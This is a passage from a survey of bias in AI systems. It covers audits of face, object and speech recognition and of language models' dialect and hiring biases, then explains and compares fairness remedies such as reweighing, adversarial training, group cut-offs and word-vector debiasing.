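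Amazon was right on the first point. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, also complained in *Note to Press* (2019) that nearly all the coverage had confused analysis with recognition. But Amazon also sold gender classification, and a 31% error rate for one group is a fault in that feature regardless of how police use facial recognition. Amazon's recognition result is hard to interpret because a strict threshold that prevents false matches also rejects some true ones, and the company did not say how many.

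Much of the market that the two studies examined has since disappeared. IBM left the face recognition business in June 2020, during the protests over racial injustice in the United States, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police, at first temporarily. In 2022 Microsoft announced it would retire its gender-guessing feature. The use of software that guesses age is still growing, because websites need to keep children out, and NIST, the US standards agency, tests this software by region and sex. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that one company, Innovatrics, recently cut its average error for East African men and women to below 3.5 years.

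The audits also had a drawback. To fix its data, IBM assembled a million faces from photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr, without asking their permission to use them to train face recognition. Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warned that audits can harm the groups they are meant to protect.

### Does the gap extend to recognition?

In December 2019 NIST published *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a large test of face recognition that the debate had lacked. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka noted that people had widely cited studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition, although those studies never tested it. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, taken from police, visa, immigration and border records.

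A recognition program turns each face into a list of numbers, then calculates how similar two lists are. If the similarity reaches a threshold, the program reports a match. A false negative is a failure to match two pictures of one person, and a false positive is a match between two different people. Raising the threshold gives fewer false positives and more false negatives. Most systems use one threshold for everyone, so if comparisons between different people in one group tend to get higher similarity scores, that group will have more false positives.

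Grother and colleagues found that error rates differed between groups for most of the algorithms. False positive rates often differed by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In the immigration photographs, false positives were most common among people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common among Eastern Europeans. They were also more common among women than men, and among children and old people than middle-aged adults.

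False negatives followed a different pattern, which depended on the photographs. In American police portraits, which use standardised lighting, Black and White people had the lowest rates. In pictures taken hurriedly at border crossings, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest rates. Better cameras could therefore prevent some false negatives, but false positives occur even in excellent photographs.

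In the study, several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training data matters. The study does not confirm this, because NIST also tests algorithms from the outside, and Patrick Grother told reporters that his team had not explored the causes, according to HSToday. Some of the most accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives, so the gap is not inevitable. NIST (2019) said that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate.

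Face recognition has improved a great deal since then, but large demographic differences remain in many products. In a June talk, *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), Grother said that a recent leading algorithm will always find a person who is in the database if the photographs are good enough and not too old. He listed demographic differences among the remaining caveats. One algorithm he showed confused two young men from Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and two young men from Ghana about once in 1,550.

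NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, covers searches of a database for people who are not in it. In its main example, the software wrongly reported a match about 200 times as often for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as often for West African women. Part of this difference comes from the makeup of the database, because a false match is more likely when the database contains more people who resemble the person in the photograph. It held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If most false matches are between women from the same region, dividing by these numbers leaves gaps of roughly 60 times for East Asian women and 50 times for West African women. The West African figure of 19 therefore looks moderate mainly because the database held few West African women.

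The harm depends on what the match is for. A false positive on a phone lets a stranger unlock it, and one in a search for visa fraud can lead to a false accusation. Police often set the threshold to zero, so the software returns a fixed number of candidates, such as 50, and an officer compares the faces. An analyst at the Washington County sheriff's office told O'Brien that bias in the software therefore did not carry over into any action taken. But Grother said in his talk that people are far worse than software at comparing strangers' faces, and he mentioned the wrongful arrests of two Black men, Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, after mistaken matches. These arrests show that human review is not a reliable safeguard, though two cases cannot show how often this happens or whether a White man's photograph would have led to the same mistake.

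### Household objects in rich and poor homes

Tests of object recognition also lacked a suitable benchmark, because the standard photographs come mostly from rich countries. For *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019), DeVries, Misra and two colleagues at Facebook used Dollar Street, a collection of photographs taken in 264 homes in 54 countries and labelled with each family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. They showed pictures of 117 kinds of household item to a model trained on public data and to services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and a smaller company, Clarifai. An answer counted as correct if any of a system's top five labels fitted the item.

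All six systems were less accurate on pictures from poorer homes. On average, accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with incomes under $50 a month than for homes with incomes over $3,500. Amazon's system was about 15 points less accurate on pictures from Somalia and Burkina Faso than on pictures from the United States. For a picture of a bar of soap in a Nepalese home, most of the systems suggested food, including cheese, bread and burgers.

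DeVries and colleagues thought some items look different in poorer homes and others appear in unexpected places, such as a toothbrush in a home without a bathroom. They attributed the errors partly to where the training pictures came from, which earlier audits had measured, and partly to language. Developers usually collect pictures by searching for English words, and searching for the Hindi word for "wedding" brings up quite different photographs. These explanations are plausible, but the companies' training data was secret, so the team could examine only public collections.

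The benchmark may also account for some of the gap. Dollar Street labels certain items by their use, so a "refrigerator" in a poor home can be a clay pot that keeps food cool. A system that answers "pot" has described the picture correctly but may be marked wrong. The people who judged the answers all lived in the United States, although DeVries and colleagues thought this made little difference. The Google DeepMind models from 2025 still showed an income gap.

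### Captions, photo labels and pronouns

Speech recognition is easier to test, because the tester only needs to know what the speaker said. The linguist Rachael Tatman tested YouTube's captions in *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions* (2017), using videos in which 80 men and women from California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland say where they come from and read out a standard list of words. She compared the captions with the list. The captions were less accurate for women than for men, and least accurate for Scottish speakers. In a blog post about an earlier round of this work, she reported that YouTube got 60% of the words right for the average man and 47% for the average woman.

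The result for women did not hold up well. Tatman and Conner Kasten tested YouTube again later in 2017, with American speakers, and found no reliable difference between men and women, but more mistakes for speakers who were not White. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues confirmed the racial gap on a larger scale, using recorded interviews and systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for White speakers. The test could not identify the exact cause, but the gap remained when people from both groups said the same short phrases, so the systems probably struggled more with pronunciation than with grammar or vocabulary.

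Sometimes a single user finds a failure that no benchmark contained. In June 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné discovered that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and blocked the label. *Wired* tested the app with thousands of animal pictures in January 2018 and found that searches for gorillas, chimpanzees and monkeys still returned nothing. *The New York Times* repeated the test in May 2023, and the app still could not find a gorilla. The block prevented the offensive labelling, but it left users without a working label and outsiders unable to tell whether the underlying model had improved.

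Google repaired its translations from Turkish more thoroughly. From December 2018 the service offered both "She is a doctor" and "He is a doctor" when the Turkish sentence did not specify a gender. Google's engineers reported in 2020 that this first method had removed only 60% of unjustified gender choices in translations from Turkish. A new method, which translated the sentence once and then rewrote it with the other gender, removed 95% and also worked for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian. This repair is possible because a translation app can display two answers, but a program that ranks job applicants has to put one applicant first.

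### Dialect and language models

Tests of language models often change only a name in the prompt, but Valentin Hofmann and colleagues changed the dialect in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They paired tweets in African American English with versions in standard American English, such as "they be feelin too real" and "they feel too real". They then asked five kinds of model, including GPT-4, what sort of person would say each sentence, without mentioning race in the prompts.

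When asked directly about Black people, GPT-4 favoured adjectives such as "passionate" and "intelligent". For speakers of the dialect, its strongest associations included "aggressive", "rude" and "ignorant". The models also matched these speakers with less prestigious jobs. In an imaginary trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In a murder case, they chose death over life in prison for 27.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

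No court decides cases this way, and a model given no other information may rely on dialect far more than it would with a full case file. More worryingly, training on human feedback had made the models' open statements about Black people more positive without reducing the hidden associations. A developer who tested only those statements would have concluded the problem was nearly solved.

### Language models as recruiters

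Tests with job applications give less consistent results, and some show the opposite of the stereotypes of 2017. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested models that convert whole documents into vectors, which recruiters can use to find the CVs closest to a job description. They put different names on the same CVs. The models significantly favoured names common among White people in 85.1% of comparisons and women's names in only 11.1%. The direction of these preferences fits Caliskan's earlier work on word vectors.

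Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had five chatbots, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 invented CVs for entry-level jobs. Women got higher scores than men with similar qualifications, while Black men got lower scores than White men. The effects were small. If an employer had used the scores with a cut-off, these differences would have changed a candidate's chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points.

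Gaps are larger when a model must choose between candidates. David Rozado (2025) gave 22 language models pairs of CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, for 70 occupations. He showed each pair twice, swapping the names the second time, so that differences in qualifications cancelled out. The models picked the woman 56.9% of the time. Men's selection rate was about 76% of women's, which is low enough to suggest possible discrimination under the US four-fifths rule. The models also tended to choose whichever candidate the prompt listed first, a bias unrelated to gender that could still keep someone from getting a job.

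The wording around the CV also matters. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) found that simple prompts telling the model not to discriminate seemed to work. But when they added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%, consistently favouring Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

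The studies used different kinds of models, tasks and prompts, so they don't establish that bias has reversed since 2017. One possible explanation is that developers train chatbots to avoid prejudice against women and minorities and sometimes overcorrect, while document-matching models receive less of this training. The experiments can't confirm this, because the researchers varied the CVs and not the training. The hiring decisions were also hypothetical, and a real employer might use the model only to discard unqualified applicants or might overrule its ranking. An employer who wants to know which groups a product favours would have to test it with their own prompt and kind of applicants, and test it again whenever the model changes.

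## Intervention experiments: making classifiers fairer

To learn how to fix the kind of failures that outside tests reveal, researchers compare a classifier's results with and without a remedy. A remedy can change the training data, the training process or the finished model's predictions. Most of these experiments use tables of personal records rather than the labs' own products. A popular choice is the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census. The task is to use facts such as age, education and occupation to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

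### Reweighing past records

Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 applicants and hired 300 of the 600 men but only 100 of the 400 women. In 2012 the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders described a way to weight such records so that sex no longer predicts who got the job. For each combination of sex and outcome,

weight = (share of applicants of that sex × share of applicants with that outcome) / share of applicants with both

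Women make up 40% of the applicants, 40% of all applicants got the job, and 10% of all applicants are women who got the job. The weight for these women is therefore 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 1.6.

| | Actual number | Number if sex made no difference | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, hired | 300 | 240 | 0.8 |
| Men, rejected | 300 | 360 | 1.2 |
| Women, hired | 100 | 160 | 1.6 |
| Women, rejected | 300 | 240 | 0.8 |

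Training multiplies the error on each record by its weight, so a mistake about a hired woman counts twice as much as a mistake about a hired man. In the weighted data, 40% of each sex got the job.

*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025) tested reweighing on the Adult data. Before reweighing, several fairness measures varied widely depending on the cut-off between "high earner" and "low earner". Reweighing kept most of them closer to zero at every cut-off, with about the same accuracy.

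Reweighing does not guarantee equal treatment, because it leaves the features alone, including possible proxies for sex such as career breaks.

### Repairing the features

Michael Feldman and colleagues proposed in 2015 to change the features instead and leave the labels as they are. Suppose the median score on an aptitude test is 70 for men and 60 for women. The method replaces each person's score with the one at the same within-group rank in a shared distribution that lies between the two. The middle-ranked man and the middle-ranked woman both get 65, and men and women who share any other rank also get equal scores. Nobody can then tell from the score alone whether it belongs to a man or a woman, but the best-scoring women are still ahead of other women.

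A setting called λ controls how far the repair goes. At 0 the scores stay as they were, and at 1 the two groups' scores match completely. At 0.5, the middle-ranked man would get 67.5 and the middle-ranked woman 62.5.

The method repairs each feature separately, so a combination of features may still reveal a person's group. It also gives different repaired scores to a man and a woman who both scored 65 on the test, which could cause legal trouble.

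### Learning a fair representation

Richard Zemel and colleagues went further in 2013 and had a program learn an entirely new description of each person. It describes people by how much they resemble each of a small number of invented "prototypes", and a classifier then uses only these resemblances. The program chooses the prototypes to minimise a weighted sum of three quantities:

a × (difference between the groups' average resemblances) + b × (information lost about each person) + c × (errors in predicting the outcome)

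If the first quantity reaches zero, the two groups have the same average resemblance to each prototype. The prediction is a weighted sum of these resemblances, so both groups also get the same average prediction, which is a form of demographic parity. The other two quantities keep the program from describing everyone identically.

In later tests, Cruz and Hardt (2023, *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*) found that the method could nearly equalize error rates, but only with a steep loss of accuracy. Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025, *Bias Begins with Data*) found that it often ranked well but sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

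### Training against an adversary

Adversarial training pursues a similar goal with two competing networks. The first is trained to predict the outcome, and the second, the adversary, is trained to predict the protected attribute from what the first produces. If even a good adversary does no better than chance, the first network is no longer revealing the attribute.

Google researchers tested this on the Adult data. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, let the adversary see the main network's internal representation, the list of numbers that it computes on the way to a prediction. The adversary adjusts itself to reduce its own error. The part of the main network that produces the representation adjusts itself to reduce

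error in predicting income − λ × adversary's error in predicting sex

The minus sign rewards it for making the adversary fail, and a larger λ puts more weight on hiding sex and less on accuracy.

Beutel and colleagues noticed that the kind of fairness achieved depends on which examples the adversary is trained on. If it is trained on both high and low earners, the network has to remove information about everyone's sex, which leads towards demographic parity. If it is trained only on high earners, the network has to remove that information only for them, which leads towards equal opportunity. As expected, in the experiments training the adversary on high earners did most to close the gap in accuracy between high-earning men and women, and training it on low earners did most to close the gap among low earners.

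Without an adversary, the network was 82.3% accurate, and the share of men it predicted to be high earners was 19 percentage points above the share of women. Training the adversary on equal numbers of men and women reduced the gaps much more than training it on the dataset's mix, which was two-thirds men. It also made the results more consistent across repeated runs, but reduced accuracy more. In most cases, training the adversary on only 500 examples, 1.5% of the training data, had a significant effect.

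Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, gave the adversary only the finished prediction. For equalized odds, they also gave it the person's true income bracket. The prediction then helps the adversary guess whether the person is a man or a woman only if predictions differ between men and women in the same bracket, which equalized odds forbids.

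They also changed how the classifier learns. Let p be the gradient of the prediction error, the direction of change in the classifier's weights that would increase this error fastest, and let q be the same for the adversary's error. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction opposite to p. Zhang and colleagues moved them opposite to

p − (the part of p that lies along q) − α × q

Removing the part along q prevents a step towards better predictions from also helping the adversary. The last term makes the adversary worse, and α sets how strongly.

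These are the error rates on the Adult test data:

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners labelled as high earners | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| High earners labelled as low earners | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The remaining gaps between men and women were small enough to be due to chance, and overall accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%. But the number of high-earning women the classifier correctly identified rose only from 325 to 327, while the number of high-earning men fell from 2,062 to 1,840. If it had decided who got a loan, two more creditworthy women would have been approved and 222 more creditworthy men refused. It would also have approved 193 more low-earning women, who would not necessarily have benefited.

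Zhang and colleagues proved that the method achieves the chosen kind of fairness if both networks converge, but acknowledged that neural networks usually violate the proof's assumptions. They called the training "touchy" because badly chosen settings quickly ruin it. At first their models tended to drift towards demographic parity, and they had to increase α gradually to get equalized odds. *Adversarial Mitigation*, a guide to the free software toolkit Fairlearn, still advises users to check the model every few steps in case it suddenly collapses.

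### Putting a price on unfairness

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal et al., 2018) shows how to enforce a fairness constraint with almost any ordinary learning algorithm. The method turns the constrained problem into a series of standard classification problems that penalize some mistakes more than others.

Take the employer with 600 male and 400 female applicants, and suppose that the model should select men and women at the same rate. In a simplified version, the model minimises

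share of wrong decisions + λ × (men's selection rate − women's selection rate)

Each wrong decision adds 1/1,000 to this total. Selecting one more man adds λ/600, and selecting one more woman subtracts λ/400. If λ is 0.1, selecting a man therefore costs as much as 0.17 mistakes, and selecting a woman saves as much as 0.25. These are the resulting costs of a mistake:

| | Rejecting someone the records call suitable | Selecting someone the records call unsuitable |
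|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.83 | 1.17 |
| Women | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The learning algorithm trains a classifier with these penalties. λ then goes up if the classifier still selects men at a higher rate, or down if it selects women at a higher rate, and the algorithm trains another classifier. Zhao and colleagues used similar multipliers to correct an image labeller's finished predictions, but here every change in λ requires training a new classifier.

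The process may swing between classifiers that favour men and classifiers that favour women, so the final product picks one of them at random for each applicant, with probabilities that balance the selection rates. Agarwal et al. reported that this compared favourably with earlier methods on various datasets. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Exponentiated Gradient Reduction*, its drawbacks include the computing needed for repeated training and the possibility that identical applicants get different answers. In Cruz and Hardt's tests, training took about ten times as long as for an ordinary model.

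### A separate cut-off for each group

Changing only how people use a model's scores takes much less work than changing the model itself. Hardt and colleagues, who worked at Google Brain, the University of Texas and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, showed how to do this in the 2016 paper that defined equalized odds.

A lender needs a separate cut-off for each group to achieve equal opportunity. If a lender using a cut-off of 620 approves 80% of creditworthy people in one group but only 60% in another, it can lower the second group's cut-off until it approves 80% of creditworthy people in that group too.

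Equalized odds is harder, because two rates have to match at once. Suppose that the score predicts repayment better in group A than in group B, with these invented figures:

| | Creditworthy people approved | Defaulters approved |
|---|---|---|
| Group B, chosen cut-off | 80% | 20% |
| Group A, strict cut-off | 65% | 5% |
| Group A, middle cut-off | 90% | 20% |
| Group A, lenient cut-off | 95% | 35% |

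No single cut-off for group A approves 80% of its creditworthy people and 20% of its defaulters. One that approves 80% of the creditworthy people might approve only 10% of the defaulters. But the lender can toss a coin to decide whether each applicant from group A faces a strict or a lenient cut-off. If the strict one approves 65% of creditworthy people and 5% of defaulters, and the lenient one approves 95% and 35%, the average rates are (65 + 95)/2 = 80% and (5 + 35)/2 = 20%, the same as in group B. Everyone in group A above the strict cut-off gets a loan, nobody below the lenient one does, and the coin decides for those in between. The lender is deliberately making worse decisions about group A, without changing any decisions about group B.

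Hardt and colleagues proved that such a late correction loses little compared with building fairness into the model, provided the original score is good. Let d be the largest difference between the original score and the best possible one in the share of people above any given cut-off, checked separately for each group and outcome. The adjusted predictor's error rate is then at most 2√2 × d above the lowest error rate that any method could achieve under equalized odds. If d is 0.01, the difference is at most about 2.8 percentage points. The guarantee is only relative, because even the best predictor that satisfies equalized odds may have a high error rate.

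### The credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues calculated what different fairness rules would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. The scores ran from 300 to 850, and the data covered Asian, Black, Hispanic and White people. A person counted as a defaulter if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the next 18 to 24 months.

Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best loans, and 82% of people with that score did not default. The team therefore assumed that lending to someone with an 82% chance of not defaulting just breaks even. This means that one defaulter costs as much as about 4.6 reliable borrowers bring in (82/18). They then found the most profitable cut-offs under each rule:

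| Rule | What has to be equal | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing; each group gets its most profitable cut-off | 100% |
| Race-blind | The cut-off | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Share of creditworthy people approved | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | Shares of creditworthy people and of defaulters approved | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Share of all people approved | 69.8% |

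A lender that ignored race gave up less than 1% of its profit, so it had little financial reason to use race. But under this rule, creditworthy Black people were much less likely to qualify than creditworthy White or Asian people. Equal opportunity removed that gap at a cost of 7.2% of the profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity cost. Equalized odds cost over twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores were most accurate for White people and the lender had to give up that extra accuracy. Equalized odds also made lending more cautious, so it was slightly harder for creditworthy people in every group to get a loan.

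How the rules rank is more informative than the exact percentages. The team chose default on any account as the outcome partly because it made the differences between the rules easier to see. Default on a particular new loan was much rarer, about 2% at a score of 620 compared with 18% for any account. The study also assumed that people would borrow and repay in the same way under new rules, though some might not.

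### Objections and replies

All of these remedies require data on who belongs to which group, which companies often lack. Group cut-offs are the most demanding, because the lender must know the group of each new applicant. Beutel and colleagues pointed out that this rules out cut-offs for many recommender systems, whose operators do not know users' race or age. Adversarial training and Agarwal's method need the information only during training, and Beutel's results with 500 examples suggest that a small sample may be enough. Hardt and colleagues argued that a company could choose the cut-offs using only summary statistics, computed without exposing individual records. This helps with privacy, but the company must still ask each applicant's group to apply the cut-offs.

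Remedies that equalize error rates also depend on recorded outcomes, which may be biased, as arrest records can be. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) tested the effect of such biases on 14 common datasets and found that even small ones could make a fairness result meaningless. Demographic parity was more robust than measures that depend on outcomes. Hardt and colleagues argued that all supervised learning needs reliable outcomes, and that someone who knows the field has to check them. This argument is reasonable for loans, where a missed payment is fairly clear, but weaker for hiring, where the record is often just an earlier manager's opinion.

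Balancing the records does not guarantee fairness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) describes a hiring study in which Sariola and colleagues resampled the data until both groups had the same base rate. The result was close to parity by the usual measures, but data from an audit study, in which researchers typically send employers matched applications from different groups, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

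Another objection is that equality can come from treating one group worse without helping the other. Zhang's 222 high-earning men and the coin tosses in group A are examples. Hardt (2016) replies in *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning*, a post on Google's research blog, that the method shifts the burden of poor predictions from individuals to the decision maker, who can invest in better ones. A lender that loses a fifth of its profit because its score works badly for one group has a reason to improve it. But the creditworthy people it turns away in the meantime still bear some of the burden, and the incentive is useless if nobody knows how to predict better. Equal opportunity avoids the coin tosses, and so can a slightly looser version of equalized odds. In an example by Cruz and Hardt, allowing the groups' error rates to differ by up to 5 percentage points made randomising unnecessary.

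The most serious objection to group cut-offs is probably legal. They treat two people with the same score differently because of race or sex, which looks like disparate treatment, and American law generally forbids lenders from considering an applicant's race. Employers face a similar risk. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because the successful candidates were nearly all White.

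Hardt and colleagues accepted that their adjustment can amount to a form of affirmative action, and defended it because it relieves the protected group of the burden of uncertain predictions. This moral argument might not persuade a court. A method that uses group membership only during training may be easier to defend, since the finished model applies one rule to everyone, but it may still work by penalising features common in the favoured group. When Zhang and colleagues included group membership as an input to a simple model trained on artificial data, ordinary training gave the favoured group a bonus. Adversarial training turned the bonus into a penalty of about the same size, which cancelled the advantage the group got from the model's other input.

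### Head-to-head comparisons

By 2018 there were many remedies, but each team had tested its own differently. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018; published by a conference in 2019) compared four of them under the same conditions. One was Feldman's repair, which three of the six researchers had helped to invent. The others changed the training process. The team used five datasets, including Adult, the COMPAS records and the New Haven firefighters' exam results, and randomly split each into training and test data ten times.

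No method was both fairer and more accurate than the others on every dataset. The same method could also look much fairer or less fair depending on how the data was randomly split into training and test sets. On Adult, for example, one method offered perhaps the best balance between accuracy and fairness towards women, but its fairness varied so much between splits that a user might prefer another. Such variation is likely with small datasets. One dataset covered only 118 firefighters, so each test set had about 39 people, and a change in one person's result could move a rate by several percentage points. Friedler and colleagues recommended that researchers always report results for several random splits.

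The comparison also showed that many fairness measures rise and fall together, so a method designed for one often did well on another. This is compatible with the impossibility theorems, and the results also showed a clear trade-off between calibration and equal error rates.

The comparison left out group cut-offs. Cruz and Hardt tested them against five other methods, including Zemel's representations and two versions of Agarwal's approach. They trained 11,000 models, mostly on US census data with up to 2.3 million records. They argued that earlier comparisons had been unfair to cut-offs in two ways:

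- Researchers applied cut-offs so as to make error rates exactly equal, while other methods only had to come close. Coming close costs less accuracy.
- The methods started from models of different quality, so a remedy could seem better just because its underlying model was more accurate.

To correct the second problem, Cruz and Hardt invented "unprocessing". They took each finished model, including those trained to be fair, and chose the group cut-offs that gave the highest accuracy, regardless of fairness. This showed how good each model's underlying scores were. They then took the model with the best scores and adjusted its cut-offs to produce every level of fairness, from none to exact equality.

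On every dataset, this one model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. Hardt had an interest in the result because he had co-invented the method, but the team published its code and tuned the competing methods extensively. The result also fits the earlier proof, because modern learning algorithms probably come close to the best possible score on this kind of data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) similarly found that the best existing remedies were already near the theoretical limit on benchmark data.

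On three of the five main census tasks, the model with the best scores came from one of the other fairness methods, perhaps because these methods use more computing power. Even then, group cut-offs were enough to turn its scores into the best available compromise between accuracy and equal error rates. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes changing the training process as typically the best way to balance accuracy and fairness. Cruz and Hardt's experiments are good evidence against this for tables of personal records, at least where the law allows group cut-offs and the user knows everyone's group.

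### Newer and larger benchmarks

Most research had relied on a few old datasets with known errors, so Simson and colleagues gathered 44, ranging from 118 to over 3.2 million records. They combined these with different protected attributes to make 136 test cases. They ran seven remedies and an ordinary model on each case, using five random divisions of the data, for a total of 5,440 models.

Zemel's representations, adversarial training and a version of Agarwal's method tended to do well, but their rankings varied widely and none was consistently best. Often a remedy had practically no effect, changing the scores by 0.01 or less. Adversarial training often made classifiers fairer only by making them much less accurate. One of the best predictors of how a remedy would perform was how easily the protected attribute could be inferred from the other features.

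This result and Cruz and Hardt's finding of a clear winner could both be right, despite the apparent conflict, because the two studies addressed different questions. Simson and colleagues compared the methods roughly as a practitioner would find them, without first bringing them to the same level of fairness, and applied the cut-offs to a simple model. Cruz and Hardt applied them to the most accurate model they could find. Group cut-offs work very well on an excellent score with plenty of data, but someone who applies a method from a toolkit to a new dataset cannot count on it to work, whichever method they choose.

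Narla's study, by a single independent researcher, supports this caution. It applied group cut-offs in eight evaluations, in areas such as criminal justice, lending and education, and measured the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions. The cut-offs reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5 points. Four cases are very few, but the result makes sense because errors in estimating the cut-offs can easily widen a gap that is already small.

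The five failures among the large gaps had a similar explanation. Each became an improvement when Narla either ignored very small groups or chose the cut-offs on data the model had not trained on. Cut-offs chosen on the training data may not work for new people. Identical runs also gave different results because the toolkit's coin tosses used new random numbers every time, until Narla made it reuse the same ones.

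A remedy that works at first may stop working when the data changes. *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (2026) presents a tool that searches for small, plausible changes in the data that would undo a remedy's benefit, so developers can find the weakness before releasing a model.

Developers do not seem to choose remedies based on the comparisons. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found that 44.8% of the GitHub projects it studied changed the training process, 37.9% changed the data and only 17.2% adjusted the finished predictions. Some developers may have had good reasons for their choice, such as not knowing which groups their users belonged to.

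There is also less evidence about the systems that laboratories are best known for. All these comparisons used tabular data, and Cruz and Hardt left images and text for later work. Group labels are scarcer for images and text, and a model's scores may be much further from the best possible ones. If they are, the proof in favour of cut-offs guarantees little, and changing the data or the training may help more.

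## Intervention experiments: removing gender from word vectors and language models

Bolukbasi and colleagues found gender stereotypes in Google's word2vec vectors and tried to remove them from the vectors themselves. They wanted "nurse" to lose its association with women and "queen" to keep it. They couldn't use the remedies for tables of personal records, which correct predictions such as whether someone will repay a loan. Word vectors don't predict anything about a person, and their makers never see the programs that other developers build them into, so there are no error rates to equalize.

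### Hard and soft debiasing

The first step is to find a gender direction. Subtracting "he" from "she" gives a rough one, but any single pair is unreliable because words have several meanings. "Man" is also an exclamation, for example, and "grandfather" is also a verb. The team used ten pairs: she and he, her and his, woman and man, Mary and John, herself and himself, daughter and son, mother and father, gal and guy, girl and boy, and female and male. Subtracting one word from the other in each pair gives ten difference vectors, d₁ to d₁₀. Principal component analysis, a standard way to find the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then picks the vector g of length 1 that makes this sum as large as possible:

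(g · d₁)² + (g · d₂)² + … + (g · d₁₀)²

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers of two vectors and adding the products. This one direction accounted for most of the variation in the ten differences.

The second step is to decide which words should keep their gender. The team picked 218 gender-specific words using dictionary definitions, then trained a classifier to find more among the 3 million entries, for a total of 6,449. They treated every other word as neutral. They admitted that these choices were partly subjective, since "nursing" is a profession open to anyone but can also mean breastfeeding.

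Hard debiasing then changes the vectors in two ways. It neutralizes each neutral word w by removing its gender part and stretching the rest back to length 1:

new w = (w − (w · g)g) / length of (w − (w · g)g)

It also equalizes pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", which may differ in more than gender. Let m be the average of the two vectors, without its gender part, and |m| its length. Then

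new grandmother = m + √(1 − |m|²) × g

new grandfather = m − √(1 − |m|²) × g

Suppose vectors have three coordinates and the first is gender. "Grandmother" is (0.48, 0.64, 0.60), "grandfather" is (−0.60, 0, 0.80) and the neutralized word "babysit" is (0, 1, 0). "Babysit" has a cosine of 0.64 with "grandmother" and 0 with "grandfather", even though its gender coordinate is 0. Equalizing gives "grandmother" and "grandfather" the same non-gender part, m = (0, 0.32, 0.70), so "babysit" has a cosine of 0.32 with both. Any neutralized word likewise has the same cosine with both words in an equalized pair.

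Equalizing can also remove useful distinctions. People speak of grandfathering a regulation but not of grandmothering one, and a program that predicts text should know this. The team's softer variant therefore makes a compromise. It applies one linear transformation, T, to all the vectors, and chooses T to minimise

‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

W contains all the word vectors, N the neutral ones and B the gender direction, and ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared entries. The first term measures how much the similarities between words change, and the second measures how much gender remains in the neutral words. A very large λ has the same effect as neutralizing. The team set λ to 0.2.

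Crowd workers had judged 19% of the top 150 "she" and "he" analogies to be stereotypes. Hard debiasing cut this to 6%, while keeping appropriate analogies such as ovarian cancer and prostate cancer. Soft debiasing was less effective. When asked for the word that relates to "she" as "doctor" relates to "he", the hard-debiased vectors gave "physician" instead of "nurse". The vectors also did about as well as before on three standard benchmarks:

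| | Original | Hard-debiased | Soft-debiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity, first benchmark (RG) | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| Word similarity, second benchmark (WS) | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| Ordinary analogies | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

The benchmarks show that the edit did little damage. The drop in stereotyped analogies is weaker evidence that it removed the bias, because the analogy search relies on nearly the same direction that the method deletes.

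### What stays behind

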